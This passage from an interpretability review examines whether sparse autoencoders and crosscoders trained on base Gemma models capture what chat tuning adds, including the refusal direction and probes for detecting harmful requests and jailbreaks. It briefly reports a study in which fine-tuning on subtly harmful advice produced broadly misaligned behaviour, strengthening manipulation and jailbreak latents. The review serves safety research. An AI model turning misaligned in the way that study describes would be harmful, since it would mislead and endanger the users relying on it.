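*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) provides the closest evidence on this for a Gemma model. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks. He compared each copy's activations with those of the original chat model, and also compared the latent strengths that Google's SAE for the original model assigned to those activations. The differences were largest at layer 22, the deepest of the three layers he tested. The table gives the cosine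 similarities at that layer at the end of training, for an SAE with 262,144 latents.

| Fine-tuning task | Training examples | Cosine of activations | Cosine of latent strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

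All four copies would have counted as "similar" under a cut-off of 0.9, yet their latents changed a lot. Chopra interprets this as a real change in the model's concepts that is not visible in the raw activations. But the same numbers would appear if latents were oversensitive to small changes. He perturbed activations to see which latents switched on or off, but only along directions in which fine-tuning had already changed them, so the test doesn't show what a random change of the same size would do.

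One comparison in the table counts slightly against the overreaction account. Training on harmful requests changed the activations a little less than training on tool calls did, but changed the latents much more, so the size of the activation change isn't all that matters. This evidence is weak because each copy was tested on text from its own task, and the tool-calling test had only 13 examples.

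The large gap between the two columns could also come from a part of the activation that is the same for every token. Suppose each activation is the sum of a fixed vector of length 10 and a perpendicular vector of length 3 that carries the information about the token. If fine-tuning rotated the informative part by 90 degrees, the cosine between the old and new activations would still be 100/109, or 0.92. An SAE can store the fixed part in its bias, so its latents mostly describe the informative part. In that case, the cut-off of 0.9 would miss many tokens whose informative part had changed, and activation similarity would explain transfer even less well than Galichin and colleagues suggest.

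### The refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B

Galichin and colleagues also looked for feature drift in refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) had shown that removing one direction from a chat model's activations stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and that adding the direction makes it refuse harmless ones. If feature drift explains refusal, some latents of the base SAE should fire on harmful requests in the chat model but not in the base model, and together they should make up this direction.

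The researchers tested this at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. They computed the refusal direction by averaging the chat model's activations over harmful requests and subtracting the average over harmless ones. They then ranked the latents by how much more strongly each fired on the harmful requests, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. They took the top latents from each ranking and found the weighted sum of their directions, with no negative weights, that came closest to the refusal direction.

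| Number of latents | Cosine with refusal direction, latents chosen from base activations | Cosine with refusal direction, latents chosen from chat activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only 5 latents were in both sets of 64. When the researchers intervened on the chat model, the direction rebuilt from the chat-chosen latents controlled refusal much better than the one rebuilt from the base-chosen latents.

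Both sets of 64 latents did better than chance. The best combination of 64 random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.17 with any given target. The chat-chosen latents are therefore related to refusal, even though their dictionary was never trained on the chat model. This is good evidence that the base dictionary contains directions the chat model uses to refuse.

The comparison between the two sets is less convincing, because the prompts had different formats. The chat model received each request in its chat template, while the base model received the request followed by a line break. The researchers took both activations from a line break, but in the chat model this was the end of the template, where an answer has to begin. Some of the 59 latents that differ may respond to the template rather than to anything that tuning changed. Running the base model with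 the chat template, or the chat model without it, would show how many, but the paper includes neither test.

The latents chosen using the chat model would probably match the refusal direction better even without drift, because the direction and the chat ranking came from the same model, prompts and token position. The latents chosen using the base model might have matched a direction computed from the base model just as well.

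A cosine of 0.51 also leaves most of the refusal direction unexplained. The best combination of the 64 latents accounts for 26% of the direction's squared length, which is the square of the cosine. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that the match is imprecise and point to their intervention in reply. The intervention shows that the part they recovered is enough to affect refusals, but not what the other 74% consists of.

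The missing 74% isn't necessarily new. The method used only 64 of 65,536 latents, and it couldn't use latents that fire less on harmful requests. The SAE's training text may also matter, because base SAEs trained on chat-focused data can approximate the refusal direction.

Adding more latents would improve the match, since the latents in a large dictionary can be combined to form almost any direction, but it wouldn't settle whether refusal is an old concept or a new one. If refusal needs a combination of dozens of old latents, one could say either that tuning recombined existing concepts, as Galichin and colleagues do, or that it created a concept for which the base dictionary has no single latent. The drift account is most convincing when one or a few latents are enough.

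### Individual latents that the chat model reuses

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched Google's SAEs for the base Gemma 2 models for latents that distinguish names the model has facts about from names it doesn't recognise. They tested the names of players, films, cities and songs. In Gemma 2 2B, one latent fires on names like LeBron James, and another fires on made-up ones like Wilson Brown, a fictional basketball player.

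Unlike the base model, the chat model was explicitly trained to admit when it doesn't know something. Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 questions about things it didn't know while adding the direction of the "unknown" latent to its activations, and it refused almost every question. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation itself, and a change that large could disturb a model in many ways, so the reverse experiment is more persuasive. When they changed the weights so that no part of the model could write along the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9B model.

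The researchers conclude that chat tuning repurposed a mechanism the base model already had. This reuse doesn't necessarily involve drift, since the "unknown" latent may fire on the same names in both models, while the later layers of the chat model have learned to respond to it by declining to answer. The IR can't detect that kind of change, because the same latents would fire before and after tuning.

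In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied a later stage of training in Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 27B and two other chat models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which it also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For comparison, they trained other copies on good advice. They then ran the models on 44 prompts and measured how strongly each latent fired on average.

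In all four models, the harmful advice strengthened latents for jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay. It weakened latents for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant. Most of the latents with the largest changes had no obvious connection to harm and concerned things like conversation structure.

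Only 7 to 27% of latents changed at all, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total change. A latent that never fires on any of the 44 prompts has an average of zero before and after, so it counts as unchanged. The percentage may therefore be low mostly because 44 prompts activate only a small part of a large dictionary, rather than because the effect is selective.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a similar measure called drift, which is a latent's average strength at the end of training minus its average strength at the start. Averaging over many examples makes drift less sensitive than the IR to latents that switch on and off near the cut-off. But drift can miss a change in what a latent fires on. If a latent stopped firing on recipes and started firing on refusals with the same average strength, its drift would be zero.

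Outside Gemma, *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that further training Qwen2.5-7B's chat model on mathematics mainly affected a small subset of latents at layer 25. All these studies use a fixed dictionary, so they can find changes in existing latents, but a direction missing from the dictionary has no latent. Their evidence that reuse is common therefore doesn't show that new features are rare.

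### Evidence for new directions

Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, argues that even light instruction tuning creates structure that base SAEs can't describe. He tuned the base version of Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 Alpaca examples with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. For each token, he subtracted the base activation from the tuned one and ran the difference through Google's base SAEs. At every layer he tested, the reconstruction error was 1.13 to 2.46 times as long as the difference itself. SAEs he trained on the differences had errors only 0.34 to 0.65 times as long as the difference.

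This result is weak evidence against re-weighting. Base SAEs learned to describe whole activations, so they would fail to describe the differences between base and chat activations even if tuning only re-weighted old latents. For example, if tuning lowers a latent's strength from 5 to 2, the difference is −3 times its direction, and an SAE can't produce negative strengths.

Prasanth K also matched each direction in his own SAEs to the closest one in Google's, and the average cosine was only about 0.071. His directions were no closer to Google's than random ones would be, since the best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.07. He compares the 0.071 with an expected value of about 0, but that is the value for a single random pair. His directions could be new, but many of them may have barely moved from their random starting values, since he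 collected the training activations from only 2,000 prompts.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* challenges a pure drift account more directly. The researchers searched a base SAE for latents whose directions were much more strongly present in the chat model's activations than in the base model's. They couldn't interpret these latents, which should have been among the easiest to recognise if chat behaviour came mainly from old latents in new roles. When they trained SAEs on the chat model's activations instead, they found chat-specific latents that they could interpret easily.

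## What training a dictionary on chat data adds

When a base SAE misses something in the chat model, researchers can fine-tune it by continuing its training on the chat model's activations, or train a new SAE on those activations from random weights. Fine-tuning can adjust the directions the base SAE has already learned. A new SAE learns its directions independently of the base dictionary, but it needs far more data.

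The compute needed to train an SAE depends largely on the number of tokens, because the language model has to process every token to produce an activation.

| Option | Chat model | Training text | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the base SAE | any | none | 0 |
| Fine-tune the base SAE | Mistral-7B | documents | 5 million |
| Train a new SAE | Mistral-7B | documents | 800 million |
| Train a new SAE | Qwen 1.5 0.5B | documents or conversations | 400 million |
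| Train a new SAE | Gemma 2 9B | documents inside the chat template | 4 billion (16K latents) or 8 billion (131K) |

### Fine-tuning on 5 million tokens

The July 2024 transfer study also fine-tuned its SAE for base Mistral. That SAE had been trained on 800 million tokens of the Pile, and fine-tuning added 5 million more, using the chat model's activations. The learning rate and sparsity penalty stayed the same, but the batch size fell from 4,096 tokens to 256. Fine-tuning therefore used 1/160 as many tokens as the original training, but 1/10 as many weight updates.

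The fine-tuned SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations on documents about as well as the chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and it used notably fewer latents per token. This was the researchers' first attempt on Mistral, and they expected better settings to improve it.

The scores include the outlier tokens that the base SAE failed to reconstruct. The 5 million tokens would contain about 11,000 of them, which is plenty of examples of a few kinds of activation. But because outliers can dominate the squared error, the scores don't show how far fine-tuning closed the gap on ordinary tokens.

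A rare concept is harder to learn than a start token. A concept active on one token in 100,000 would appear only about 50 times during fine-tuning. Concepts specific to conversations may not have appeared at all, since the fine-tuning text still came from the Pile. The researchers also didn't test whether the fine-tuned latents were as interpretable as those of the SAE trained from scratch, and they noted that the method would be less useful if the latents were less interpretable.

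### Gemma 2 9B's chat SAEs never saw a reply

Google trained new SAEs for the 9B chat model instead of fine-tuning the base ones. Lieberum and colleagues wrapped each pretraining document in a template that made it look like a long user message the model was about to answer. The text ended there, so the training data contained no replies.

The refusal direction is usually measured at the tokens just before a reply. These tokens appeared once per document, and probably very rarely after a harmful request. The team suggested fine-tuning on real chat interactions as a next step.

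### Changing the text and the model separately

The four researchers who ran the July 2024 tests went on to compare training texts after one of them found that a base SAE for Gemma 2 2B needed many latents to express the refusal direction. To find out whether the training text was the cause, they trained four SAEs with 32,768 latents each at layer 13 of Qwen 1.5 0.5B (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*). For both the base and chat models, they trained one SAE on the model's activations on the Pile and another on its activations on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. All four SAEs had 400 million training tokens, the same settings and Qwen's chat template around the text.

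The table gives the scores of the two SAEs trained on the chat model.

| Training text | Test text | L0 | Increase in loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conversations | conversations | 57 | 0.390 | 81.2% |
| documents | conversations | 75 | 0.502 | 75.4% |
| documents | documents | 63 | 0.280 | 80.8% |
| conversations | documents | 71 | 0.616 | 74.2% |

On conversations, the SAE trained on conversations left about a quarter less of the variance unexplained than the SAE trained on documents, and it used 18 fewer latents per token. But it did badly on documents, raising the loss by 0.336 more than the document SAE did. On conversations, the document SAE raised the loss by only 0.112 more than the conversation SAE. An SAE trained only on conversations could therefore be a poor choice for studying how a chat model processes a web page or report pasted in by a user.

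The difference was much larger for refusal. The researchers computed the refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and rebuilt it from each SAE's top latents, much as in the refusal test on Gemma 2 2B. The document SAE needed more than 32 latents to beat a single latent from the conversation SAE.

The conversation SAE's latents were also easier to understand. Its top two fired on template tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and its third fired at the end of harmless ones. The document SAE's top latent also fired on template tokens, but often at the end of a reply, and its second fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Removing the single latent direction that best matched the refusal direction also stopped refusals more effectively when that latent came from the conversation SAE than when it came from the document SAE.

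Kissane and colleagues suggest the cause is how often a concept occurs in the training text. Harmful requests are rare in the Pile, so a latent for them would hardly reduce the SAE's training loss. Text that mentions harm is more common, and the document SAE had a latent that fired on words like "bomb" and "terrorists". A larger dictionary might have room for the rarer concept, but changing the training text is more direct.

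The comparison across models supports this explanation. The SAE trained on the base model with conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with documents, and its closest latent was also nearer to that direction than any latent in the other SAE. For refusal, at least, the training text mattered more than the model. This is encouraging for transfer because a dictionary can learn a direction close to refusal without using the chat model's activations. However, Gemma Scope's base SAEs may represent refusal poorly because they were trained on documents, and the 9B chat SAEs may have the same weakness.

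Part of the advantage may come from measuring the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt, which is part of the template. In conversation data, many such tokens follow real requests, while in the wrapped documents they follow only text that nobody wrote as a request. An SAE trained on 100 million tokens of instructions without replies also beat the document SAE, so replies weren't necessary for this test. It remains unclear how much of the gain came from the harmful subject matter and how much from ordinary requests before the template tokens.

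Text also may not matter more than the model for reconstruction as a whole. In the July tests on the same Qwen model and layer, explained variance differed by 17 points between the base and chat SAEs, but by only about 6 points between training texts. The July SAEs used fewer latents and the text had no template, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable, but the difference is still a reason to limit the claim to refusal.

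Kissane and colleagues list several limitations of their study. They studied one very small model, trained only one SAE for each combination, and used an older type of SAE with an L1 penalty. The replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M also came from other chatbots, so the SAEs didn't learn from anything Qwen had written.

### Detecting harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a larger test on Gemma, which they described in a 2025 post on negative results with SAEs. They tested whether SAEs help detect that a user wants to do harm, including when the request contains a jailbreak. They suspected that the original chat SAEs for Gemma 2 9B were at a disadvantage because they had never been trained on replies. So they trained new SAEs only on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing Gemma Scope SAEs on it.

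The researchers compared these SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each of the 3,584 numbers in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and labels the prompt harmful if the total is high enough. The weights are learned from labelled examples. For the SAEs, they gave the classifier the strengths of one or a few latents instead of the full activation. They hoped this would make it rely on real concepts and ignore accidental patterns in the examples.

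The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent by adding instructions, such as asking only how many words the text contained. They tested generalisation on another 3,850 prompts, which used different datasets, jailbreaks and innocent instructions. A classifier that had only learned the style of the training prompts should have failed on these.

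The researchers scored each classifier by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The linear probe at layer 20 scored 1.0 on the training prompts and over 0.999 on the new ones. The best single latents did much worse. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, though these classifiers still generalised less well to the new prompts than the linear probe.

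The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions to test whether the information was still there. On the new prompts, these probes scored 0.048 lower than a probe on the real activations when the reconstructions came from the original SAE, and 0.039 lower when they came from a fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning therefore recovered only about a fifth of the score lost in reconstruction. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that chat data helped mainly by concentrating information about harmful intent in fewer latents, and less by restoring missing information.

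The way the team added chat data made little difference to performance on the detection task. Training from scratch and fine-tuning gave similar results, as did starting from the base SAEs or the original chat SAEs. The researchers also tried resetting some latents to random values before fine-tuning, in case the existing latents were too fixed to learn anything new. They also tried adding the detection task's own prompts to the training text. Neither change had a significant effect on detection. They warn that the setup may be too noisy to reveal small differences, so these results don't prove that the methods are equally good.

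The team did find some differences in interpretability. A language model described what each latent responds to, then used the description to predict how strongly the latent would fire on new text. More accurate predictions gave a latent a higher score, and latents that fired often counted for more in the average. SAEs fine-tuned from the base SAEs scored slightly better than those fine-tuned from the original chat SAEs, as long as no latents were reset. Resetting latents could lower the score, perhaps because the fine-tuning was too short for the new ones to develop. The team generally advises taking an SAE trained on pretraining text and fine-tuning it on "a bit of chat data".

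### Losing to a linear probe

Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of these results and other disappointing tests. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the detection task doesn't test the main claims about SAEs. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not classify better than a linear probe, because the probe learns directly from labelled examples of what it has to detect. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that people care about harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

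Marks is right that a linear probe has a large advantage when labels are available. His objection applies less to the comparison between the original and fine-tuned SAEs, because both had the same task and the same disadvantage. Fine-tuning on chat data made individual latents better detectors of harmful intent.

Other work also supports linear probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could match them even at tasks where SAEs had seemed promising, such as spotting poor data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found that probes on the residual stream outperformed Gemma 2 SAE features at detecting whether a question is answerable.

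Smith and colleagues still found SAEs useful for finding an error in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers corrected this before the final tests, and the correction also helped the linear probe. A linear probe gives one score and no description of what it responds to, so they might not have noticed the problem without the SAE.

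### Gemma 3's chat SAEs learned from real replies

Each Gemma 3 chat SAE is a fine-tuned base SAE, and McDougall and colleagues also changed the training text. They took user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and used the Gemma models to generate the replies. These SAEs were trained on the chat model's activations on its own answers, unlike the Gemma 2 9B chat SAEs and the Qwen ones.

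The team reports that starting from the base SAE made training converge faster and kept the number of active latents more stable. It also makes the two dictionaries easier to compare. Latent 500 in the chat SAE began as latent 500 in the base SAE, so a researcher can measure how far its direction has moved and compare the texts on which it fires in each SAE. If the two SAEs were trained separately, the researcher would have to match their latents by similarity.

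McDougall and colleagues also say that this approach preserves the latents' interpretability. The experiments on Gemma 2 9B are better evidence for this than the July 2024 tests they cite, because only the Gemma 2 9B experiments measured interpretability.

### Choosing among the three options

Reusing the base SAE is a sensible first step for Gemma 2 2B, because it requires no new training and many of its latents already have published labels. It is most likely to work for concepts that are common in ordinary documents, such as biology or the names of famous people. It is riskier for refusals, the start of a reply, or anything else that depends on the chat format, even if its reconstruction score is good. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how well an SAE does on practical tasks.

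If the concept is missing or spread over dozens of latents, fine-tuning the SAE is the better next step. The Mistral result suggests that a few million tokens can be enough to adapt an SAE to a new model. At 500 tokens per reply, 5 million tokens is 10,000 replies, which a 2B model can generate with little compute. But nobody has shown that this is enough to learn a rare chat concept, so the training text should contain many examples of the behaviour. The chat model's own replies are also safer training data than documents inside a template. After fine-tuning, the old labels are provisional because any latent may have changed.

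There is little evidence that training an SAE from scratch on chat data is worth the extra compute for ordinary use. In the one direct comparison on a Gemma chat model, an SAE trained from scratch was no better than a fine-tuned one at detecting harmful intent. Training from scratch may be more useful for studying what instruction tuning added, because a fine-tuned SAE starts from the base model's concepts and may stay close to them even where the chat model has something new. But a new chat SAE will also learn thousands of concepts that the base model already had, and the researcher then has to work out which ones are new.

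If someone only needs to detect a known behaviour and has labelled examples, a linear probe takes less compute than any of the three and will probably work better.

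## Crosscoders trained on Gemma 2 2B base and chat together

A base SAE can't show what instruction tuning added, because it has no latent for a concept that the base model lacked. An SAE trained on the chat model may have one, but nothing marks that latent as new. Comparing the two SAEs latent by latent doesn't reliably identify it, because even SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents if they start from different random weights.

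A crosscoder avoids this matching problem by learning one dictionary from both models at once. Each latent has two directions, one for each model, and their lengths suggest which model uses the latent. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a note they described as preliminary. They designed crosscoders mainly to follow concepts through the layers of one model, but also used them to compare two models.

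Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing, after the "diffs" that programmers read to review changes in software. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea to an OpenAI team in 2018. The team hoped that someone who had already checked one version of a model could focus on what had changed in the next.

### The crosscoder equations

The researcher feeds the same text to the base and chat models and takes both activations for each token at the same layer. For Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder therefore receives 4,608 numbers per token, twice as many as an SAE. For each latent $i$, the encoder computes one firing strength from the two activations together:

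$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_i^{base} \cdot x^{base} + e_i^{chat} \cdot x^{chat} + b_i\right)$$

The vectors $e_i^{base}$ and $e_i^{chat}$ determine which patterns the latent responds to in each model. ReLU leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

The decoder then uses the same strengths to reconstruct both activations, but with a separate set of directions for each model:

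$$\hat{x}^{base} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{base} + b^{base} \qquad\qquad \hat{x}^{chat} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{chat} + b^{chat}$$

Suppose one latent fires with a strength of 10 at the end of a harmful request. Its direction has a length of 0.04 for the base model and 0.50 for the chat model. It then adds a vector of length 0.4 to the base reconstruction and one of length 5 to the chat reconstruction.

Training minimises this loss, averaged over tokens:

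$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x^{base} - \hat{x}^{base} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert x^{chat} - \hat{x}^{chat} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert d_i^{base} \rVert_2 + \lVert d_i^{chat} \rVert_2 \right)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is an L1 penalty, which multiplies each latent's firing strength by the sum of the lengths of its two directions. The latent in the example adds $\lambda \times 10 \times (0.04 + 0.50) = 5.4\lambda$. If the penalty left out the lengths, training could halve it without changing either reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

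### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

Penalising the sum of the two lengths favours removing a short direction more strongly than the more obvious choice, which would be to join the two directions into one long vector and penalise its length. For the example latent, the sum is 0.54, while the joint length is the square root of 0.04² + 0.50², or about 0.5016. Removing the base direction would lower both figures to 0.50. This reduces the sum by 0.04, about 25 times as much as the 0.0016 reduction in the joint length.

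Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the joint length gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active latents. But they used the sum in all their experiments, and recommend the joint length only where finding model-specific latents doesn't matter. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up at Anthropic, that the joint length doesn't produce latents exclusive to one model.

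The loss is therefore partly responsible for the clear separation between shared and model-specific latents. A latent that one model hardly uses would have a short direction for that model under either penalty, but the sum tends to shrink it to zero.

### The relative norm difference

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compare the two lengths with a score called the relative norm difference:

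$$\Delta_{norm}(i) = \frac{1}{2}\left( \frac{\lVert d_i^{chat} \rVert_2 - \lVert d_i^{base} \rVert_2}{\max\left(\lVert d_i^{chat} \rVert_2,\ \lVert d_i^{base} \rVert_2\right)} + 1 \right)$$

For the example latent, the difference in length is 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46. Dividing by the longer length gives 0.92, and adding 1 and halving the result gives a score of 0.96. The score is 1 if the base direction is zero, 0.5 if the two directions are equally long, and 0 if the chat direction is zero.

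Minder and colleagues sort the latents of their Gemma crosscoders into three groups. The last column follows from the formula.

| Group | Relative norm difference | What it means for the lengths |
|---|---|---|
| base-only | 0 to 0.1 | the chat direction is at most 20% as long as the base direction |
| shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | the shorter direction is at least 80% as long as the longer one |
| chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | the base direction is at most 20% as long as the chat direction |

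The example latent is chat-only, although its base direction isn't exactly zero. Latents that score between these bands belong to no group.

The score also depends on how long the models' activations are. If the chat model's activations were 30% longer throughout, a latent that was equally useful to both models would need a chat direction about 30% longer and would score 0.615, just outside the shared band. Minder and colleagues found that Gemma's chat activations were longer, which raised the scores they measured. Scaling each model's activations to the same average length before training prevents this.

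The score says nothing about whether the two directions point the same way. Researchers check that separately, using the cosine similarity between them.

### Three clusters in Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they compared the lengths of each latent's decoder vectors for the two models, the latents formed three clusters, which they interpreted as specific to the base model, shared, and specific to the fine-tuned model. Each model-specific cluster contained between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, so the two together made up about 1% of the dictionary.

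In almost all the shared latents, the two directions were closely aligned. The researchers took this to mean that the latents represented the same concepts and did the same job in both models. A few thousand shared latents had directions with a very low or negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but they didn't investigate further.

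These misaligned latents matter for transfer, because a base SAE can miss a concept whose direction has changed, even though the concept isn't new.

The model-specific latents were harder to understand. Some latents specific to the base model represented conversations that conflicted with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But the researchers had picked out the most striking examples, and most model-specific latents had no obvious meaning. They often found clearer latents by starting from a particular token and looking at which ones fired on it.

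Lindsey and colleagues also compared the crosscoder with applying a base SAE to a fine-tuned model. The base SAE can show old concepts firing in new situations, the kind of change Galichin and colleagues later called feature drift. The crosscoder describes the difference through concepts that belong to only one model. Lindsey and colleagues expected the crosscoder to be the better choice when fine-tuning takes a larger share of total compute. Instruction tuning usually takes far less compute than pretraining, so by that reasoning Gemma isn't an especially favourable case for the crosscoder.

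### The October 2024 replication on Gemma 2 2B

In the same month, Kissane and colleagues, who had run the July 2024 transfer tests, trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It has 16,384 latents and uses the residual stream between layers 13 and 14, halfway through the model. They released the crosscoder with its code, *crosscoder model diff replication*.

The training data was 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The researchers dropped the start token of every text because its activation has an unusually large norm. They also scaled each model's activations to an average norm of 48, so an overall difference in norm between the models shouldn't affect the comparison of directions.

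A crosscoder needs both models to process identical text, but Gemma's chat template often disrupted the base model, so the researchers marked the turns with the plain words "User:" and "Assistant:". This kept the base model working normally but removed the template tokens, where chat behaviour might be most visible. The researchers recognised that some chat latents might fire mainly on those tokens.

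On a mixture of text like the training data, 81 latents fired on an average token. The crosscoder reconstructed both models about equally well:

| Measure | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Increase in loss | 0.488 | 0.453 |
| Share of loss recovered | 95.4% | 95.7% |

The similar scores show that one dictionary can serve both models, but neither reconstruction is very accurate. A loss increase of 0.453 means that the probability of the correct next token fell, on geometric average, to about 64% of its original value. Each reconstruction also misses more than a fifth of the variance, which could include some of what tuning added. The researchers considered the crosscoder good enough for interpretability research but saw substantial room for improvement.

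The latents again formed three clusters. Kissane and colleagues counted about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model. Their code divides the length of the chat direction by the sum of the chat and base directions' lengths, so its scores differ slightly from the relative norm difference. When the base direction is one fifth as long as the chat direction, for example, their formula gives 0.83 instead of 0.9. Minder and colleagues later sorted the same 16,384 latents with their own score and found 265 chat-only, 98 base-only and 14,652 shared latents. The other 1,369 had scores between the ranges for these groups.

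About 89% of the latents were shared. As in Claude, the directions of most shared latents were closely aligned, though a few had very low or negative similarity. The alignment is good evidence because the code starts each latent with two unrelated random directions, so training had to align them.

This result helps explain why base SAEs reconstruct Gemma 2 chat activations fairly well. If most concepts have nearly the same direction in both models, a dictionary fitted to the base model already contains most of the directions needed to reconstruct the chat model's activations. But the crosscoder covers only one layer, and the proportion of shared concepts could be different in other layers.

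### The latents that Kissane and colleagues described

The researchers looked at only a few latents and reported the most interesting. They thought chat-only latent 2325 fired at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant began its answer. Other researchers measure the refusal direction near this position, so a base SAE without such a latent could miss something important to chat behaviour.

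Base-only latents were often hard to understand at a glance. One, latent 12698, seemed to fire when the assistant started to respond to an instruction. The Claude crosscoder also had a base-only latent related to assistants, which fired on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. Kissane and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning might have to replace the base model's outdated representations of assistants.

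Shared latents were usually easier to interpret and resembled those of an ordinary SAE. For example, latent 15 fired at the end of acronyms in brackets and made a closing bracket more likely in both models.

*Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), from the MATS training programme for AI safety researchers, describes another replication. The project used layer 13 activations from the same two models, with text from LMSYS-Chat-1M and from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. One of its key findings was a set of highly interpretable features specific to the chat model. This was more encouraging than the result on Claude, where most model-specific latents were unclear.

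### How much the counts depend on the settings

Minder and colleagues trained a larger crosscoder with the same L1 penalty on the same models and layer. Their results show how much the number of chat-only latents can vary.

| | Kissane and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 16,384 | 73,728 |
| Training tokens | 400 million | 200 million, used twice |
| Training text | the Pile and LMSYS-Chat-1M | FineWeb and LMSYS-Chat-1M |
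| Latents firing per token | 81 | 101 |
| Explained variance, base / chat | 77.9% / 77.6% | 83.6% / 84.9% |
| Base-only latents | 98 | 1,437 |
| Shared latents | 14,652 | 53,569 |
| Chat-only latents | 265 | 3,176 |

The second dictionary is 4.5 times as large but has 12 times as many chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues suggest that the smaller crosscoder has fewer partly because of its size and partly because its training text lacked Gemma's chat template. Many of the chat-only latents in their own crosscoders fired mainly on template tokens.

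Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest why dictionary size would matter so much. A shared latent is penalised for two directions but reduces the error in two models, while a model-specific latent brings about half the penalty and half the benefit. When a dictionary has room for only some of the useful concepts, training therefore favours the shared ones. A small crosscoder may leave out many chat concepts as a result, so the 265 chat-only latents can't be taken as a count of what tuning added.

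Chat-only latents can also make up a larger share of the latents that fire than of the dictionary. In smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that model-specific latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Minder and colleagues also found that they fired more often on Gemma. If the tenfold ratio from the Claude models held for the smaller Gemma crosscoder, chat-only latents would be under 2% of the dictionary but about 13% of the latents firing on an average token.

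Gemma also has more chat-only than base-only latents in both crosscoders, whereas the Claude models had nearly equal numbers. Kissane and colleagues didn't know whether this came from Gemma or from their training setup. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the method on artificial activations, for which they had set the true number of concepts in each model. The crosscoder's model-specific latents followed the true proportions, so the researchers concluded that the equal numbers in Claude probably came from their models or training setup, not from the method. Gemma's imbalance would be expected if tuning added more concepts than it removed, but the test on artificial data supports that explanation only indirectly.

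### Reading chat-only latents as new concepts

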